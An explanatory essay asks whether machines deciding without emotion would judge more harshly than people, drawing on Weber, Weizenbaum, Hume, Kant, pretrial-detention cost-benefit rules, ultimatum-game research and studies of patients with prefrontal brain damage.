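# Would machines that reason without emotion make harsher decisions than people?

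## What does it mean to say that a logical machine would be harsh?

Courts, welfare agencies and armies use computer systems to make or advise on decisions about people, such as who waits for trial in jail, who receives a benefit and whom a weapon strikes. People have long worried that a machine would make these decisions by pure logic and would therefore be uncompromising. They reason that a computer cannot feel sorry for a defendant the way a human judge can.

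Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A machine decides by logic alone.
2. Whoever decides by logic alone decides without emotion.
3. Emotion, above all pity and empathy, is what softens human decisions.

The claim that machines would make harsher decisions than people in the same position seems almost obvious, partly because "harsh", "logic" and "emotion" each have several meanings. A finding that supports the claim under one set of meanings can be irrelevant under another.

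### Four meanings of "harsh"

Severity is how heavily a decision burdens the person it concerns. A five-year sentence is more severe than a three-year sentence for the same crime, and refusing a benefit claim is more severe than paying it. Researchers can measure severity by comparing figures such as average sentence lengths or refusal rates.

Rigidity means applying a rule the same way whatever the special circumstances. It is hard to detect from averages. A better test is to change a detail that would move most people, such as a sick child at home, keep the legally relevant facts the same, and see whether the decision changes.

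To make a sacrificial judgement is to approve of harming one person because it prevents greater harm to others. In the standard example from moral philosophy, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander into its path. Many people would describe the person who pushes as cold, but that person could be acting out of concern for the five.

Escalation is a move to more forceful action in a conflict, such as answering a warning shot with a missile. A military system with an unbreakable rule never to fire first would be extremely rigid, and that rigidity would keep it from starting the shooting.

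An invented case helps to distinguish rigidity from severity, which are especially easy to confuse. A benefits agency requires people to claim within 30 days of losing a job. One claimant spends the last week of that period in hospital and files on day 32. A program compares the dates and refuses the claim. The refusal is severe for this claimant, and the program's rigidity is the cause. An official with discretion, meaning the authority to depart from the usual outcome in a particular case, could have excused the delay.

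But the same program pays every eligible claim that arrives by day 30, including some that a suspicious official would have delayed with questions. Whether the scheme is severe in general depends on the agency's deadline. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 claimants miss the 30-day limit, and the program refuses all 40. Suppose also that a second agency sets the limit at 10 days but lets its officials excuse anyone with a good reason. If 300 of every 1,000 claimants there are late and the officials excuse 50, the second agency refuses 250, about six times as many as the first, even though it makes exceptions.

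### Three things called "pure logic"

The program in the example checks whether the facts meet a condition in a written rule and returns the outcome the rule specifies. Its decisions depend on what the rule includes. If the rule extends the deadline for a hospital stay, the program pays the claim. But if the rule contains an exception such as "unless the claimant had good cause", somebody has to determine what counts as good cause before the program can run.

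Maximising expected value is a different procedure that starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to how good or bad each outcome is. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Say there is a 95% chance that the hospital story is true. Refusing an honest claimant counts as −10, paying a dishonest one as −20, and getting either case right as 0. Refusal then has an expected value of 0.95 × −10, or −9.5, and payment has 0.05 × −20, or −1. The decision-maker therefore pays, whether or not the claim was late. An equally logical calculation would lead to refusal if the utility function counted only the agency's spending, say −1 for any payment and 0 for any refusal.

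A machine can also predict from data, using a statistical model trained on past cases to produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to do something. The model might estimate a 5% chance that this claim is dishonest. Whether the claim is paid then depends on the agency's cut-off. An agency that investigates every claim scoring above 10% will pay this one, but one with a cut-off of 3% will hold it back. The score also depends on the records, because the model cannot take hospital stays into account if the records leave them out.

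A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, does not fit any of these descriptions well. Its developers first train it on a vast body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They then train it further, using examples and ratings of good answers. For models known in the industry as reasoning models, this further training also rewards working through a problem at length before answering. The result is a network of billions of numbers. No programmer has written the benefit rules into it as a list of conditions, and it does not come with a table of values for outcomes, even though its training used numerical rewards. Its training did begin with prediction from data, but it learned to predict text rather than whether a claimant is honest.

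An LLM's reply to the late claim reflects how people write about deadlines, illness and excuses, and the kinds of answer its developers rewarded. Human writing on those subjects contains plenty of both sympathy and officiousness. The reply also depends on instructions, since a user can tell the model to enforce the deadline strictly or to act as a lenient caseworker. Chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Nobody can work out from the idea of a logical machine how an LLM will treat the claimant. That takes experiments, as does settling whether such a model has internal states that work as emotions do.

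### Emotion, empathy and compassion

An emotion is a state such as fear, anger, guilt or pity. In people, it usually concerns something in particular, feels like something, and inclines the person to act. Empathy means sharing or imagining what another person feels. Compassion is concern for another's suffering and a wish to relieve it. It does not require sharing the feeling, so a nurse can want a patient's pain to stop without hurting too. Empathy can also occur without compassion, as when a torturer imagines what a victim fears and exploits it.

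These differences give reason to doubt the third premise. The official who opens the late claim may pity the claimant, but may also be irritated by the fourth late form of the morning, and irritation makes refusal more likely. A machine without emotions would feel neither. So the argument works only if the emotions that soften decisions outweigh the ones that harden them, which is a factual question whose answer varies with the official and the case. Compassion can also affect decisions through the rules themselves. Legislators who care about sick people can write the hospital exception into the rule, and a program that applies the exception pays the claim without feeling anything.

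### Weber's official and Weizenbaum's computer

The idea of deciding without feeling is older than the computer. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) made it central to his account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, parts of which are reprinted in the reader *The Anthropology of the State*. Weber says a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other forms of administration as a machine does with production by hand. Its officials work *sine ira et studio*, without anger or passion. The more perfect the bureaucracy, the more "dehumanized" it is, in Weber's word, and the more completely it removes "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements" from official business.

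Weber excludes hatred as well as love from official business, so the passage gives no reason to expect severity. He contrasts the official with the lord of older societies, who acted from personal sympathy, favour and gratitude. Such a lord could be merciful to one subject and ignore the next, and Weber connects the demand for equality before the law with the wish to end that kind of personal favour.

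Weber concedes in a parenthesis that bureaucracy is rigid, which makes it harder to handle each case in the way that suits it best. He adds that formal equality does little for people without property, who want the law to even out their chances in life. He also describes a picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and puts out a verdict at the bottom, with reasons read mechanically from the code. His contemporaries angrily rejected this picture, and Weber suspected they did so because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come rather close to it.

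*Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia article, presents Weber's model as an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified construction for analysing actual cases, not a description of real offices or a recommendation. The official in the model does more than follow rules, since Weber held that every bureaucratic act rests on either applying a norm or weighing ends and means. These correspond roughly to two ways of programming a machine to decide, by applying rules or by calculating expected value.

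Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against giving such decisions to machines in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script parodied a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. In the book's opening, reprinted in part by the magazine *Computers and People* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls his shock that practising psychiatrists saw the program as the beginning of automated therapy, with one computer system handling several hundred patients an hour. He had thought that a therapist must take part in the patient's experience, largely by recognising it with empathy.

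Weizenbaum made a similar argument about courts. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he allows that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes more of the passage, including his reason, which is that we don't know how to make computers wise and so should not yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. Weizenbaum also refused to call a computer's decision a judgment if it came from logic alone, because such a process could have only one outcome. That description fits the program with the 30-day rule much better than it fits an LLM.

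Later summaries of Weizenbaum's argument emphasize human qualities. According to Just Tech's page on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom and should therefore never make important decisions. According to his obituary in The Independent, he believed that human decisions contain emotional and ethical subtleties that no one could codify.

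Weizenbaum thought a computer ought not to act as a judge even if it passed exactly the sentences a wise human judge would pass, so his argument does not predict that computers would be severe. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to the Stanford computer scientist who had reviewed his book, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that this intelligence would remain alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs, because a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's. He even accepted a degree of detachment, writing that surgeons have to distance themselves psychologically from the patient in order to cut, so long as somewhere they hold on to a perception of the patient as a whole person.

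Buchanan (1976), another Stanford computer scientist, found the principle behind this hard to apply. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he pointed out that treating people as anonymous is sometimes desirable, as in voting. He also said that the argument, taken to an extreme, ranks even the worst human decision-makers above the best programs that will ever exist. This objection matters when asking whether machines are harsher, because the fair comparison is with the judges and officials who actually do the work, including those who are tired and irritable.

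### What people expect of a computer judge

There is good evidence that many people expect computers to be tougher judges. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports six experiments with 2,664 participants in the United States. In the first four, participants read that a bus had killed a woman's dog and that the Blue Bus Company was on trial for it. The evidence was either witness testimony or the company's share of the buses in the area. Participants then predicted whether a human judge or an autonomous computer would find the company guilty.

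Participants in the study by English and colleagues expected the computer to convict more readily in every experiment and with both kinds of evidence. In the second experiment, the average rating for the likelihood of conviction was 5.30 out of 7 for the computer, 4.61 for the human judge, and 4.36 among participants who imagined deciding the case themselves. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people also see AI judges as less fair than human ones, but that is a preference about who should judge, whereas English and colleagues asked participants to predict the verdict.

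In the fifth experiment, 707 participants read about a taxi that had either run a woman over or rushed an injured woman to hospital, and predicted whether each judge would punish or reward the taxi company. They expected the computer to punish more readily than the human, by 0.88 points on the 7-point scale, but also to reward more readily, by 0.50 points. People seem to expect a machine to act on whatever evidence it has, which looks like severity when the evidence points to guilt. The remaining 0.38-point difference may reflect a further belief that machines are punitive, or it may arise because, as English and colleagues acknowledge, the hit-and-run is probably more bad than the lift to hospital is good.

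These findings concern people's beliefs about computers; no computer decided any of the cases. The experiments also don't establish why participants held those beliefs. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people expect machines to be rigid, with little emotion and a tendency to overlook what is distinctive about a case. English and colleagues suggest another explanation for the convictions, which is that participants may have assumed a computer cannot feel uncertain and so would act on an 80% chance without hesitating. If that is right, participants thought a computer judge lacks doubt, and none of the six experiments asked whether they thought it lacks pity.

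## Can reasoning alone make a decision harsh or lenient?

This section assumes that a machine decides by logic alone, which is the first premise of the argument. Philosophers disagreed long before computers existed about whether people can work out what to do by reasoning alone, or only how to get what they already want.

### Hume on reason and ends

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) makes the classic case for the second view in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume divides reasoning into working out abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and working out causes and effects from experience. He argues that neither kind moves people to act unless they want something. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes. If he didn't care about the debt or its consequences, the total would give him no motive to act.

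Hume then argues that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason has no impulses. He also argues that a passion cannot be false. A belief is false when it misrepresents the world, but anger, like thirst, doesn't represent anything. Hume calls a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears something that doesn't exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that won't work.

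Hume concludes that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does nothing contrary to reason. People often quote this example alone, which makes reason sound monstrous. But in the next sentence Hume says the same of a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, so perfect reasoning is as compatible with extreme kindness as with extreme selfishness.

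Hume returned to the point in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to a later book. In his example, a man says that he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason.

A machine that only reasoned could estimate how likely a burglar is to offend again after three years in prison and after five. It could not choose between the sentences until somebody specified how much weight to give future victims, the burglar and what burglars deserve. On Hume's view, a machine with no goals would be neither harsh nor lenient, because it would have no basis for deciding anything. If a working machine gives severe sentences, the explanation must include the goals its designers gave it or its training produced.

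Hume also argues that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason, which explains why a harsh decision can seem purely logical. His examples include benevolence, kindness to children and resentment. A judge who calmly imposes a long sentence may be acting from resentment without noticing it.

### Kant on duty and punishment

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) never answered these arguments of Hume's directly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, but he held that pure reason can determine the will by itself. It does so through the categorical imperative, a command that binds all rational beings whatever they want. One version requires people to act only on principles they could will to be universal laws. Another forbids treating anyone merely as a means.

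Kant derives a duty to help others without appealing to pity. In *Groundwork*, he considers a person who resolves never to help anyone. Kant allows that a world where everybody lived this way could exist, but he argues that the person could not consistently will it, because he will sometimes need help and his own law would leave him no hope of getting it. A follower of Hume can reply that the conflict depends on the person wanting help, and a want is what Hume said was necessary. This reply is especially strong for machines, because a machine that never needed help could perhaps will a world without help and face no conflict, though Kant's ban on treating people merely as means might still constrain it.

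Kant is notoriously strict about punishment. Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* reprints the main passage with a commentary. Kant holds that a court may punish people only because they have committed a crime, and must give them exactly what they deserve. He imagines a condemned man who agrees to undergo dangerous medical experiments on condition that he is spared if he survives. Kant says the court must refuse, however much the doctors would learn. He also says that if an island people agreed to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in the prison.

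These conclusions are severe and rigid, and Kant reaches them without anger. He says that nobody may punish out of hatred and that people have a duty to be forgiving. The same reasoning protects defendants. In one of Duindam's examples, a state punishes a woman it knows is innocent because this will deter criminals and calm the public. Kant's theory forbids this whatever the benefits. It also forbids executing people for speeding, even if the threat would save more lives than the executions took.

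A machine that maximised expected value could disagree with Kant about all of these cases. It would spare the last murderer if the execution did nobody any good, and it would accept the medical bargain if the research was valuable enough. But it might also punish the innocent woman. Both ways of reasoning have some claim to being rational and neither needs emotion, yet Kant's is harsher in some cases and gentler in others.

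According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that no procedure can spell out how to apply every principle, so people also need judgement and experience. They need emotional sensitivity too, for instance to tell whether an act of generosity is more condescending than kind. He also thought people had an indirect duty to cultivate compassion. An emotionless decision-maker might therefore know the principles of duty but misapply them, which is a reason to expect clumsy decisions more than severe ones.

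### When should a court jail someone before trial?

Numbers make it easier to see how much a decision depends on values. Courts in the United States can jail accused people before trial to prevent crime. Many people think a state should never jail unconvicted people for this reason, but constitutional law permits it when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson interpret this as a cost-benefit test.

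Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit an offence if released, *C* the harm the offence would do, and *D* the harm done by detention. Releasing the defendant does an expected harm of *pC*, while detaining them does a harm of *D*, assuming detention prevents the offence. A decision-maker who wants to minimise total harm therefore detains the defendant when *pC* is greater than *D*, which means when *p* is greater than the detention threshold, *D*/*C*. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derive the same rule in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, using a single number for the harm of a detention, measured in crimes prevented.

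Suppose there are 100 defendants. Fifty have a 10% chance of offending, 30 have a 30% chance and 20 have a 70% chance, so releasing everyone would lead to 28 offences on average. If *C* is 100 and *D* is 20, the threshold is 0.2 and the rule detains 50 people. Raising *D* to 60 raises the threshold to 0.6, and the rule then detains 20. The table also includes two more extreme values of *D*, and its last two columns give averages.

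| Harm of detention (*D*) | Threshold (*D*/*C*) | People detained | Detainees who would not have offended | Offences by people released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 100 | 72 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 50 | 27 | 5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The logic is the same in every row. The number of people in jail falls from 100 to none only because someone assigned a different value to the harm of jail.

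A threshold of 0.2 means being willing to jail up to five people to prevent one offence. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calls this kind of ratio the "number needed to detain" and notes that American legal doctrine has no consensus on how much risk justifies detention. A program that applies the rule still needs a figure, so somebody has to choose one.

To find out what the figure should be, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare being in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. For a month's detention to prevent an aggravated assault, *D* therefore equals *C* and the threshold is 1, so even a defendant who was certain to commit the assault would only just reach it. In the highest-risk group identified by one widely used tool,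 the chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month was 2.5%, so a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one offence.

Shorter detention is easier to justify. In *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, a version of the argument for general readers published in The Appeal, Mayson and Stevenson say that two weeks in jail might be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault during those two weeks. The threshold would also be lower if the feared crime were murder, because *C* would be much larger than for an assault.

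American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day, some because they might flee or cannot afford bail. Survey answers about an imagined month in jail are a rough guide to how bad a real one is. Even so, a machine that calculated from those answers without emotion would probably detain far fewer people than the courts do.

The calculation assumes that detention prevents the offence. If it prevented only half the expected harm, perhaps because some defendants offended after their release instead, the threshold would double. With *D* at 20, it would rise to 0.4, and the rule would release the 30 people in the middle group. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used the random assignment of judges to estimate the effects of detention. They found that it reduced crime before trial but had no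 detectable effect on later crime. It also made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and a full estimate of *D* would have to include this.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues make two further simplifications, treating all violent crimes as equally costly and detention as equally costly for every defendant. Dropping the second makes the rule less rigid. Suppose the cost of detention, *D*, is 20 for most people but 60 for the sole carer of a young child. If both have a 30% chance of offending, the rule releases the carer and detains a defendant without dependants. The rule doesn't need emotion to make this distinction, but somebody has to record the child and estimate the harm, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that individual costs are often hard to estimate.

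### Would a logical machine refuse to compromise?

An uncompromising person would rather lose something than give way. Economists study this behaviour with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. *Follow the heart or the head?* explains that a responder who wants to maximise income should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer with the same aim should offer the smallest amount possible. If offers are in whole dollars, a self-interested responder should therefore accept $1 and let the proposer keep $9.

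Real players are much less accommodating. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refuse most offers below about 20%. Anger seems to be one reason they won't compromise. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reviews research showing that making people angry increases their willingness to punish others at their own expense.

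Researchers dispute how much of this behaviour emotion explains. *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* linked refusal more closely to sadness, disappointment and disgust than to anger. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) compared the ordinary game with a version in which the proposer keeps the money even after a refusal. Responders refused less often when refusing could not hurt the proposer, which suggests that they were pursuing a goal, such as a fair outcome or a penalty for greed, rather than simply having an outburst. Players with brain damage that dulls emotion provide a more direct test of emotion's role.

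A machine could pursue the same goal. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) points out that refusing becomes rational once the utility function includes fairness. Suppose a machine values each dollar it receives at 1 and each dollar of difference between the two shares at −0.5. An offer of $2 out of $10 leaves a difference of $6, so accepting is worth 2 − 3, or −1. Refusing is worth 0, so the machine refuses. It would accept an offer of $4, which is worth 4 − 1, or 3.

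Even a purely selfish player can have a reason never to yield. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. Paying more would now cost him so much that the seller must accept his price or lose the sale. The buyer gets a better deal because he has given up the freedom to compromise.

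A responder in the ultimatum game could gain in the same way by making a binding commitment to refuse anything under $4. A proposer who cared only about money would then offer $4 instead of $1. This works only if the proposer knows about the commitment and believes it before making the offer. A visible temper can have a similar effect. *The Social Power of Regret* reports that proposers make more generous offers to responders who show anger. A computer could be even more convincing if the other side could inspect its program and knew that nobody would override it. But if both sides commit to incompatible demands, neither gets anything.

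Schelling's reasoning can also support a rigid rule. If the benefits agency with the 30-day limit never excuses a late claim, people have a stronger reason to file on time. But that doesn't help a patient who can't file on time because they are in hospital. Refusing that patient's claim helps only if excusing it would lead other people to invent hospital stays, and the agency would need evidence about claimants to know whether that would happen.

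### Values missing from the calculation

A better argument for expecting a maximiser to be ruthless is that its utility function may give no weight to something people care about. The maximiser will then give up any amount of that thing for the smallest gain in something that does count, because the loss doesn't enter its calculation.

If the designers of the detention rule forget to include the harm of jail, *D* and the threshold are both 0. The rule then detains all 100 defendants, 72 of whom would have committed no offence, and it would do so even if each had a one-in-a-million chance of offending. Setting *D* very low would also be bad, but the rule would still release people who posed almost no risk.

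Designers can easily leave something out of the objective they give a program. The utility function that Corbett-Davies and colleagues use covers only the immediate costs and benefits of detention, as they point out, and not the long-term effects of a policy. Using data from Broward County, Florida, they also found that optimising for public safety alone, which gives no weight to avoiding racial disparities, can produce stark ones.

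Leaving out a value can also make decisions too lenient. If the designers left out the harm to victims, *C* would be 0 and the rule would release everyone, however dangerous. The argument implies harsher decisions only when the missing value is the welfare of the person being judged.

A human official told to minimise crime would probably be reluctant to jail all 100 defendants, because the official cares about things the instruction didn't mention, perhaps partly out of pity. But Stevenson and Mayson suspect that American courts already give detainees' welfare less weight than potential victims' welfare. They suggest that people may see the accused as criminals who have forfeited their right to liberty, or may care less about their welfare because they are disproportionately Black, brown and poor.

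## How do people judge when brain damage has dulled their emotions?

If pity and empathy soften decisions, people who have lost much of those emotions should judge more harshly. Researchers can test this by studying adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region at the lower front of the brain. The damage often comes from a burst blood vessel or the removal of a tumour. These patients tend to keep their intelligence and their knowledge of moral rules but feel far less compassion, shame and guilt. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews early cases in which the injury profoundly changed a patient's personality and behaviour.

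### Two theories of what emotion does

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied many of these patients, set out the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis in *Descartes' Error* (1994). When people consider an option like one that went badly before, their bodies react slightly, perhaps with sweating palms or a tight stomach. The feeling marks the option as bad before they have thought through the consequences. Damasio held that the vmPFC helps trigger these reactions, which curb risk-taking, impatience and callousness toward others. Someone without the markers could still reason about an option but would get no bodily warning.

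The psychologist Joshua Greene developed a theory of moral judgement from two versions of the trolley dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can save five people from a trolley by pushing a very large man off a bridge into its path. In the switch dilemma, someone can save the five by pulling a lever that diverts the trolley onto a siding, where it will kill one workman. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, but people are more willing to pull the lever than to push the man.

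Greene's dual-process theory attributes the difference to two competing processes. A slow, deliberate process favours the option that saves more lives, while a fast, emotional one makes people averse to harming someone directly, and this aversion is much stronger for pushing someone than for pulling a lever. Psychologists usually call the decision to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. They call the refusal "deontological", after theories of duty such as Kant's.

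In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that dilemmas like the footbridge case produced more activity in areas that researchers then connected with emotion. But a scan can't show whether the emotion caused the judgement or followed it. Patients with vmPFC damage offer a better test. If emotion stops people from pushing the man, patients who feel less of it should be more willing to push him.

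### Sacrificing one person to save several

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 written scenarios to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides of the brain. Twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people responded to the same scenarios. The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A clinician who did not know the study's hypotheses judged that five of the six had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that the sixth was more mildly impaired.

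The patients answered much like everyone else on the 18 scenarios with no moral content and the 11 "impersonal" dilemmas, like the switch. They differed only on 13 of the 21 "personal" dilemmas, in which the participant would harm somebody directly. These 13 were the ones that divided opinion in the comparison groups. In one of them, the participant must decide whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of saying yes to the 13 dilemmas were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. If a healthy person had a 30% chance of saying yes, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a chance of about 67%.

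In the other eight personal dilemmas, there was little reason to do harm. In one, a parent could abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient rejected the harm in all eight, so the injury had not made them ruthless in general. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients without the usual emotional reaction fall back on rules they know explicitly, which are to save as many people as possible and not to harm anyone. That explains why they answered normally when the rules agreed, but not why saving more people should take priority when the rules conflict.

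With only six patients, the difference from the healthy group on the divisive dilemmas barely reached statistical significance, but studies of other patients found a similar difference. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several studies that found more sacrificial judgements after frontal brain injuries and in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, a disease that shrinks the front of the brain and blunts emotion. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 13 patients with this dementia went further than Koenigs's patients and were more willing than healthy people to accept harm even in low-conflict dilemmas.

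Researchers have also measured emotion during the task through small changes in sweating. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes work by Moretto and colleagues, who found that healthy people with stronger reactions were less likely to endorse the harm. Patients with vmPFC damage endorsed it without showing this reaction. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had stronger reactions than healthy people and endorsed the harm less often.

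### Refusing an unfair offer

A result from the ultimatum game, in which refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, looks inconsistent with this. In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had patients with vmPFC damage respond to 22 proposers, whose offers ranged from an even split of $10 down to $1. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did.

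Frith and Singer (2008) point out in *The role of social cognition in decision making* that the two results conflict if the damage simply reduces emotion. Less emotion would explain why patients agree to push the man off the bridge. But healthy people turn down low offers partly out of anger, so less emotion should have made the patients accept them.

Koenigs and colleagues explain this by proposing that the injury affects different emotions in different ways. The patients feel little compassion or guilt and are emotionally flat most of the time, but they can become unusually angry when somebody frustrates or provokes them, because the vmPFC also helps people control their tempers. The dilemmas describe imaginary harm to strangers, whereas a stingy offer is a slight to the patients and involves their own money.

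Families often describe these patients as newly irritable and impulsive, which fits this account. Still, a refusal doesn't prove that a patient was angry, because people also turn down low offers for the sake of fairness. There is separate evidence that guilt declines. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* describes six patients' choices with a utility function that counts unequal payments as a loss, with separate weights for behaviour that guilt or envy normally produces.

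If the account is right, the patients were uncompromising because they still felt anger but could no longer control it. A machine without anger would not have that reason to refuse. The ultimatum game results therefore don't support the idea that removing emotion makes a decision-maker less willing to compromise.

The effect of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also depends on where in the region it occurs. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients with such damage chose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. As a group, they worked less for the other person than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did. But damage towards the side of the region made patients more helpful than those with injuries elsewhere, while damage near the midline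 made them less helpful.

### Judging failed attempts and accidents

Courts usually consider what a defendant meant to do as well as what happened. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, separated intent from outcome using 24 short scenarios, each in several versions. In a typical scenario, a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee. In the attempted-harm version, she thinks the powder is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. In the accident version, she thinks it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies.

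Nine patients with vmPFC damage, five of them from the earlier dilemma study, rated how permissible each action was. They judged failed attempts to harm more leniently than either comparison group did. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, whereas healthy adults usually condemn failed attempts more. Their ratings of accidents and successful attempts were normal.

Young and colleagues suggest that these patients have trouble reacting emotionally to things they have to infer, such as intentions, but respond normally to a death because it is concrete. *It is the outcome that counts!* (Ciaramelli, Braghittoni and di Pellegrino, 2012) also found leniency towards attempted harm, but its patients judged accidents more harshly than the comparison groups did. A judge who weighed outcomes this way would be too lenient towards the failed poisoner and might be too harsh on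 the woman who made a terrible mistake.

Psychopathy produces a different pattern. It is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave 48 similar scenarios to 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin. The psychopathic prisoners rated accidents as more acceptable, averaging 4.63 on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable), compared with 3.84 for the others. The groups' ratings of attempted and intentional harm did not differ reliably.

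| Group | Attempted harm | Accidental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nine vmPFC patients (2010) | More lenient | No difference |
| vmPFC patients of Ciaramelli and colleagues | More lenient | Harsher |
| Psychopathic prisoners (2012) | No difference | More lenient |

The psychopathic prisoners may have been lenient because the victim's suffering affected them less, so they judged mainly by the innocent intention. The study was small and the difference was only just significant. But if that explanation is correct, it counts against the claim that empathy softens decisions. A judge may feel empathy for the victim too, and empathy for someone who died drinking poisoned coffee is a reason to blame the person who poured it.

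### Is willingness to sacrifice a concern for everyone?

People without brain damage also differ in how much they feel for others. In the study that lists the patient research, people with more alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, made more sacrificial judgements, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim. *Turning off the empathy switch* also links low concern for the victim to choosing the sacrifice. The evidence on psychopathy is less consistent. Young and colleagues' review of earlier dilemma studies found no reliable difference between psychopaths and other people.

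Utilitarians are supposed to care about everybody equally, so it would be odd if indifference to one person's death made someone a better utilitarian. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues argue that researchers have failed to distinguish willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others from impartial concern. People show impartial concern by giving money to people in poor countries or refusing to favour compatriots over distant strangers. When Kahane and colleagues measured both attitudes, they found that people who accepted such harm had no more impartial concern than others, and sometimes had less.

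Kahane and colleagues also cite research on people who donated a kidney to a complete stranger, a highly impartial act of kindness. These donors have higher empathic concern than other people and are better at recognising fear in faces, whereas psychopaths are worse at it. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) goes further and argues that most people who would push the man are applying ordinary moral ideas and don't have anything like a utilitarian outlook.

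Greene and others disagreed, arguing in a 2018 paper led by Paul Conway that sacrificial judgements do reflect concern for the greater good. They used process dissociation, which estimates a person's inclination to maximise welfare separately from their inclination to avoid causing harm. Separate estimates are needed because a person can approve the sacrifice either from a strong wish to save the five or from a weak objection to killing the one.

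The same ambiguity makes it hard to compare patients with machines. In the footbridge dilemma, a program that maximised total welfare would push the man because it gave all six lives equal weight. If it controlled any money, it would also send much of it to the poorest people it could reach. A person with little compassion might push the man too, but keep the money. The two could therefore give the same answer to the dilemma and differ in how much they help others.

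### Do the answers reveal how people reason?

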